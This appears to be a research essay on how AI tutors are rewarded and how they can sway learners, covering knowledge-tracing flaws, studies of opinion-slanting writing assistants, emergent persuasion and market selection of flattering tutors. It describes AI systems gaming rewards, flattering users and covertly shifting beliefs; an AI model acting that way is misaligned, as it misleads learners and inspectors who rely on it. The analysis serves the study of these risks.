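Pupils may benefit from tutoring because of the work they do themselves. Chi, Siler and colleagues, in *Learning from human tutoring*, distinguish three explanations for why tutoring works: what the tutor does, what the pupil does, and the interaction between them. The later *Why students learn more from dialogue* favours the explanation that tutored pupils get many chances to answer questions, ask them and respond to prompts. Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl, in *How to Make Instructional Explanations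 in Human Tutoring More Effective*, say that tutors' own explanations often dominate a session but rarely help the pupil learn. If this is right, a judge could reward much of what makes tutoring work by checking whether the tutor gets the pupil to do the reasoning.

The evidence on praise is also relevant to tutors that are not rewarded for improving a pupil's mood. VanLehn cites a review of hundreds of feedback experiments in which praise slightly lowered performance, by 0.17 standard deviations. Some pupils may still need praise, but leaving it out would probably do little harm on average.

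Human tutors can help a pupil without an accurate picture of her mind, as their poor diagnoses show. But they want their pupils to improve and see each pupil's work as they go, so this evidence doesn't show that they would teach as well if they didn't care about results.

The computer programs are better evidence on that point. Such programs have usually worked from rules and hints that people wrote, so they were not rewarded for changing a student's mind, yet they did about as well as human tutors. Their designers did care about results, though, and could rewrite a hint that failed. Their gains may also be smaller than they look. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 trials, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, but the gains depended heavily on whether the test was locally written or standardised.

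### Estimating what a pupil has mastered

Teaching programs can't see a pupil's mind, so many of them estimate it by **knowledge tracing**, which uses her past answers to calculate the chance that she has mastered each skill. In a simple version, suppose the program starts with a 40% chance that a pupil can add fractions. A pupil who can add them gets a sum right 90% of the time, and one who can't gets it right 20% of the time by guessing. After one right answer, the chance that she has mastered the skill is

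(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

After three right answers in a row it is 98%. Fuller versions add a small chance that she learns the skill with each attempt.

Suppose the pupil has learned the false shortcut, and in each of the three sums both fractions have a 1 on top. She gets all three right, and the program reports 98% for a skill she doesn't have. Like the human tutors, the program records which correct knowledge is missing and has no way to record a false rule.

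The harm depends on how developers use the estimate. If the tutor only uses it to choose the next exercise, the tutor teaches poorly by moving on too early, but is not rewarded for doing so. If developers reward the tutor for raising the estimate, training will favour the shortcut because it is the quickest way to earn the reward.

Developers have used such estimates in both ways. *RLTutor* (2021) trains a teaching strategy on a knowledge-tracing model instead of live students, because reinforcement learning needs far more practice than students could provide. This avoids experimenting on real students, but the strategy can exploit any flaw in the model. In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026), the program takes the learner's current condition as input, recommends what to study next, and is rewarded for the immediate learning gain.

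*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses a reward that doesn't require an estimate of what she knows. The program chooses how hard the next exercise should be. It earns nothing if the student fails, and if she succeeds it earns the exercise's difficulty, measured from the easiest one available. The expected reward is

(a − a_min) × σ(x − a)

where a is the difficulty, a_min is the lowest difficulty, x is the student's ability, and σ turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. Setting a_min to zero, a student with ability 2 gives the program an expected reward of 0.73 for an exercise of difficulty 1, 1.00 for difficulty 2 and 0.81 for difficulty 3. For a student with ability 0, difficulty 1 is the best of the three. The program learns to match exercises to students, though the paper acknowledges that this isn't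 a direct measure of learning.

This reward still depends on the student's answer. It is fairly safe because the program can only choose exercises, so it has no way to flatter the student. If developers used the same reward for a tutor that talks, the tutor could get the highest reward by setting the hardest problem and telling the student the answer.

The evidence on whether rewarding progress improves teaching is mixed. *Proactive and Reactive Engagement of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Education* (2023) cites a systematic review of strategies trained by reinforcement learning and tested on students. Over half beat every alternative in their trial, but a large minority did not. Bassen and colleagues rewarded their system for the difference between a student's scores before and after a course, according to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement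 Learning*. *Reinforcement learning for the adaptive scheduling of educational activities* reports that the system compared well with two simpler methods on learning gains, number of assignments and dropouts taken together.

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed attempts to use reinforcement learning to sequence teaching activities. They concluded that this had worked best when theories from psychology constrained it, as *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports. The constrained systems could still earn rewards for students' results, so this isn't evidence that developers can do without those results. But it suggests that results alone are a weak guide, and that existing knowledge about teaching can make up for some of the weakness.

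Developers can write such knowledge into the reward. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) concerns when students should get access to generative AI. Its reward is the sum of five terms: one for finishing the task, one that penalises wasted time, and three from theories of learning. One of these theories is productive failure, the idea that struggling with a problem early on can help a student later. A term based on it can reward the tutor for that struggle straight away.

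### Teaching what no human knows

All of this depends on people having already taught the subject. Psychologists learned about productive failure by measuring other students. Because earlier pupils also wrote 1/6 + 1/6, the judge can identify a good reply to that mistake. A process reward for teaching is based largely on what worked for earlier learners. If an AI discovers something nobody has taught, there are no earlier learners to base the reward on.

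Chess provides a small real example. The program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that guided its play but were less typical of human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new ones.

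The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero by studying its moves, although it explained nothing and nobody had rewarded it for changing their minds. This is evidence that experts can pick up a machine's ideas without a tutor trained on their progress. The evidence is limited because there were only four players and no comparison group, and some of the improvement could be practice. The researchers also chose the concepts by testing what another network could learn from them, so the results of teaching still influenced what the grandmasters saw.

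The grandmasters could also check what they had learned by using a strong chess program to evaluate moves. They needed little help because they had spent their lives working out why moves are good. An ordinary player might have learned nothing from the same solutions, and would need explanations adapted to her.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose a language model that would adapt in this way. It would talk with a person, build up a picture of what she understands, and use that picture to help her understand the model, including ideas that no human has had. The picture could serve only as an input to the model's explanations. But they compare the model to a teacher who knows that her success will be measured by how well her student understands, and a training reward based on that measure would be an end-state reward.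 They accept that the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with a model that may be deceptive, which is roughly the situation of the inspector who has to approve the bridge.

The alternative is to write a process reward before anyone has taught the idea. Accuracy and completeness, two of PEARL's eight qualities, depend on a reference answer, which nobody has for a new discovery. A judge could still score most of the others, such as whether the tutor asks for the learner's reasoning, keeps the amount of information manageable and changes its approach when she is stuck. But a tutor could do all of these well while teaching something false. For the new bridge, the reward could produce a patient, attentive tutor that teaches the inspector the wrong theory of metal fatigue.

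The judge would also have trouble with adaptation. He can see that the inspector is stuck, but if he doesn't understand the idea either, he can't tell what she has misunderstood, or whether she has instead noticed a real flaw.

An end-state reward could fill part of this gap if the AI's new theory of fatigue also applies to existing bridges, because developers could then score the inspector's predictions of strain readings from those bridges. This would help find explanations that work for her even when nobody can describe them in advance. But it would also bring back the AI's incentive to control her beliefs, and a shortcut that predicts the readings on every bridge with a gauge might fail on the new one.

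Developers might need to reward the AI for the learner's progress only at first. The first engineers to learn the theory will misunderstand it in particular ways, and someone can list their mistakes. A judge who has learned the theory and read the list can then score explanations for later engineers, much as a teacher can score explanations of fractions. But the first engineers would get the worst explanations, and they might also have to decide whether to approve the bridge.

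## Can an AI influence learners without being rewarded for it?

If developers reward an AI tutor only for the text of its explanations, it gets no reward for changing what pupils think, but it can still influence them. Its wording may have a slant that nobody noticed, or it may have learned to persuade from another task. Families may also prefer the tutors that happen to charm their children.

### Opinions in an autocomplete box

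In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Nobody had trained the assistant to change the writers' minds, but hidden instructions made it argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

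People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The ease of accepting a suggestion instead of writing a sentence probably doesn't fully explain this, because people took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant, and their opinions changed too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 59th. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

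Few people noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% saw that its suggestions were unbalanced.

Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If good arguments had persuaded them, the posts should have moved that way gradually. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests, though not as a strictly causal explanation, that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. An inspector shown only three favourable test results out of ten is in a similar position.

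*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and further than when people read its suggestions as static text. Warning people about the bias, before or after, didn't reduce the shift. Good tutors get pupils to put the reasoning into their own words, but an AI tutor that helps a pupil finish her sentences may influence her more than a textbook would.

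Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. They also measured opinions in the same session. The experiment therefore shows that slanted text from an AI can change people's opinions even when the AI isn't rewarded for changing them, but it doesn't show that ordinary AI systems are slanted enough to matter.

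### Accurate history with a slant

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested an AI that nobody had told to take sides. They asked 1,912 Americans to read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the teaching of minority cultures. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher, or to take a liberal or conservative view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

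| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o as historian and teacher | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o with a liberal view | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o with a conservative view | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summaries moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. The shift was small, and it wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Wikipedia may also have a slant, so the comparison shows that the two texts affect people differently but doesn't show which is neutral. Still, this resembles a tutor teaching true facts while shifting opinions it had no reason to shift, which a check for false claims wouldn't catch.

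A slant can also affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries made the product sound better. An inspector who reads an AI's summary of the wind tests instead of the reports could become overconfident in the same way.

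Developers could try to reduce the slant by changing the reward, if a judge can measure the slant. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, show how a judge might do this. They told nine language models to turn people's arguments into posts, or to improve posts people had written, while preserving the meaning. They then scored the opinion in each text before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When one of Google's Gemma models improved posts, it pushed them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

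Asking a model for its opinion isn't a reliable substitute for this measurement. Across models and topics, the models' stated opinions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the slant they added. For example, the models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to slant posts against it.

Unlike an edited post, a lesson has no original to compare it with, so the judge has to decide what a neutral version would look like, and may share the tutor's slant. For the new bridge, nobody knows how confident a neutral explanation should sound.

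An AI's influence sometimes comes simply from its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature on the social network X in which the AI model Grok explains a post. On posts about abortion, Grok supplied context that agreed with the post more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. They traced this to one guideline that X had given the model. In such cases, changing a line of instructions might do more to change the AI's influence than changing the reward.

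### Do small shifts add up?

Unintended influence does little harm if beliefs are stable, which is the condition Farquhar and colleagues set for their method. Some evidence suggests that beliefs are fairly stable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, for example, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months.

But a pupil may use her tutor every week. If those effects faded at a steady rate, people lost between 4% and 8% of what remained each week. Suppose each lesson gives the same small push. Then

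long-run shift = one lesson's push / share lost each week

which comes to between 12 and 23 times the push from a single lesson. That is surely too high, because hearing the same slant for the twentieth time should matter less than hearing it for the first. But it shows how effects that fade can still build up when the lessons keep coming.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged, on each of 300 trials, whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They switched about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased. The researchers had told them that the AI was trained for the task, so some deference was reasonable. Opinions on strikes may also be harder to shift than impressions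 of faces.

People influence each other too. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a group whose members hold on to some of their original opinion and otherwise adopt what they read from the others, after an AI has edited it. Suppose a team of engineers each think there is a 50% chance that the bridge design is sound, and an AI polishes their emails. It makes each email sound slightly more confident:

confidence in the email = 0.9 × writer's confidence + 0.1 × 0.9

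The first emails therefore express 54% confidence. If every engineer weights his original opinion at 0.2 and his colleagues' emails at 0.8, the group settles at about 61%. The AI's edit added four points, and the discussion raised the increase to eleven, though nobody has run a new test. If the inspector then asks several engineers, she may take their agreement as independent support.

The evidence for this amplification comes from a mathematical model and simulations on real social networks, not from measurements of people's opinions. The amplification also depends on how much people listen to each other. In the bridge example, engineers who gave half the weight to their original opinions would settle at about 54%.

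Rewarding the tutor for leaving pupils' opinions as they were would give it an incentive to preserve those opinions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish this from giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences. They think giving it no incentive is often better, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. A less intrusive remedy is to audit the tutors by randomly assigning them to pupils and asking the pupils about subjects the tutors weren't supposed to influence. Shu and colleagues did roughly this for history.

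### Habits from other training

Developers rarely build a tutor from scratch. To make ChatGPT's study mode, OpenAI worked with teachers, scientists and experts on teaching to write special instructions for its model. The model itself learned from large amounts of human text and from training for other tasks. A process reward for explanations covers only part of a tutor's training.

Some of an AI's habits probably come from the text it was trained on. Models from different companies had similar slants in experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, who suggest that overlapping training data from the internet may be the cause. If so, an inspector who uses a second company's model to check an explanation for slant may be using a model with the same slant.

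Agreeing with the user may be another such habit. While preparing their writing assistant, Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3's suggestions would follow a participant who argued strongly against the assigned side, so they had to add hidden instructions to keep it on that side. This behavior makes sense for a system that learned by continuing text, but it is a bad habit in a tutor. If a pupil writes "1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5 because", she needs to be corrected, but a system like this might give a reason for the wrong answer.

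*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in simulated everyday conversations where nobody had asked the models to persuade. The models' replies contained more of these techniques than people's Reddit replies on the same topics. The models relied mostly on information, while people relied more on emotion. The study classified the techniques but didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Teachers also supply information, so a high count is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

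Training a model on one kind of persuasion can also affect its conversations about other topics. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers trained models to imitate examples of persuasion on harmless topics. This could make a model more likely to persuade people on controversial and harmful topics without being asked. The models learned from examples and were not rewarded for changing minds. Something similar might happen if a company trained a model to sell phone contracts and then used it as a tutor.

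The effect depended on the method. The researchers also tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. Steering models towards persuasive traits didn't reliably make them persuade more, so the retraining result may not hold for other kinds of training. The retraining result also concerns how often models try to persuade, not how often they succeed.

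Changing the reward can reduce these habits if the judge penalises them. Macina and colleagues found that training tends to preserve habits that don't lower the reward, so leaving the learner out of the reward isn't enough. A teacher who reads the tutor's messages can mark down pushiness in a fractions lesson, but she may never see what the same tutor writes when a pupil asks about an election. Developers could also keep sales conversations out of the model's training and test the finished tutor on subjects its lessons didn't cover.

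### Choosing a tutor

Even if the tutor has no such habits to begin with, people choose which tutors to keep using, and this can bring back an incentive that training had hidden. Krueger and colleagues showed how this can happen, using a simple game in which a program decides each round whether to invest. Investing lowers its score by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always invests averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for one that never does.

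The researchers rewarded each program only for the current round, as in myopic training, so it should have learned not to invest. With ordinary training, it almost always did. Then, keeping the reward within each program's own training the same, they trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of programs from the best fifth. Programs that invested by chance did better and spread, and large groups often ended up investing.

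A tutor could spend a minute charming the pupil, which makes today's lesson slightly worse and tomorrow's easier. Myopic training discourages this. But if schools drop the lowest-rated tutors each term and buy more of the highest-rated ones, they may select tutors that happen to be charming.

Judging each tutor on a single lesson might not prevent this influence. In the game, selection favoured investing even when the researchers compared programs after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that invests now probably also invested last time, so it already benefits from that earlier investment. Similarly, on the day of the test, a charming tutor has pupils it already charmed the day before.

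Their remedy was to move the programs around, so that the benefit of an investment went to whichever program came next. In the game, this reduced investing to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it failed in a simulated news recommender. Schools could rotate tutors between pupils in the same way. This might do little harm, since rotation did none in the experiments with human tutors that VanLehn described. But families who pay for a tutor they like are unlikely to agree to swap it every week.

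A small preference for agreeable AI can have a large effect over time. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who used the agreeable AI rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than people who used the critical one. Suppose this meant that a flattering tutor kept 13% more of its pupils each term than an honest one, and that pupils who left chose new tutors in proportion to how many pupils each tutor had kept. If flattering tutors started with 10% of pupils, they would have 27% after ten terms and 56% after twenty, even if no developer had trained a tutor to flatter. Real families also care about marks and price, which could speed this up or reverse it.

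Developers also respond to what users like. In 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* announced a plan to train the mode's behaviour into the main models after learning what works through "iteration and student feedback". OpenAI was also looking for ways to make the mode more engaging, such as clearer pictures, goals that carry over between conversations, and more personalisation. These are ordinary features of good teaching rather than flattery, but students may still approve of a tutor for the wrong reasons, as users did with the GPT-4o update.

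Besides approval, OpenAI's measurement suite tracks engagement, persistence, and how students plan and check their own studying. Schools can add exam results and attendance. The suite also measures how far students direct their own studies instead of following the model, which could expose a tutor that keeps students coming back by making them dependent on it. OpenAI expects no single best target and wants educators to help decide the trade-offs. These measures are a better basis for choosing a tutor than thumbs-up ratings, but choosing this way still favours tutors that change students' results. OpenAI's plans also don't show what other companies optimise.

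No change to the training reward can stop this kind of selection, because the selection is among finished products. Changing who chooses and what they look at could help. For instance, a school could choose its fractions tutor by the results of an outside audit, where being likeable would help a tutor less.

The bridge case is worse because the customer may not be the learner. If the construction company pays for the explainer, it has a reason to keep whichever one gets its designs approved. Explainers that make inspectors overconfident would then win more business, even if every developer had trained them with a process reward. A public regulator with no stake in approval could choose and pay for the explainer instead, but it would still need a way to tell which explainers are honest. Asking the inspectors which one they found most convincing would bring back the same problem.
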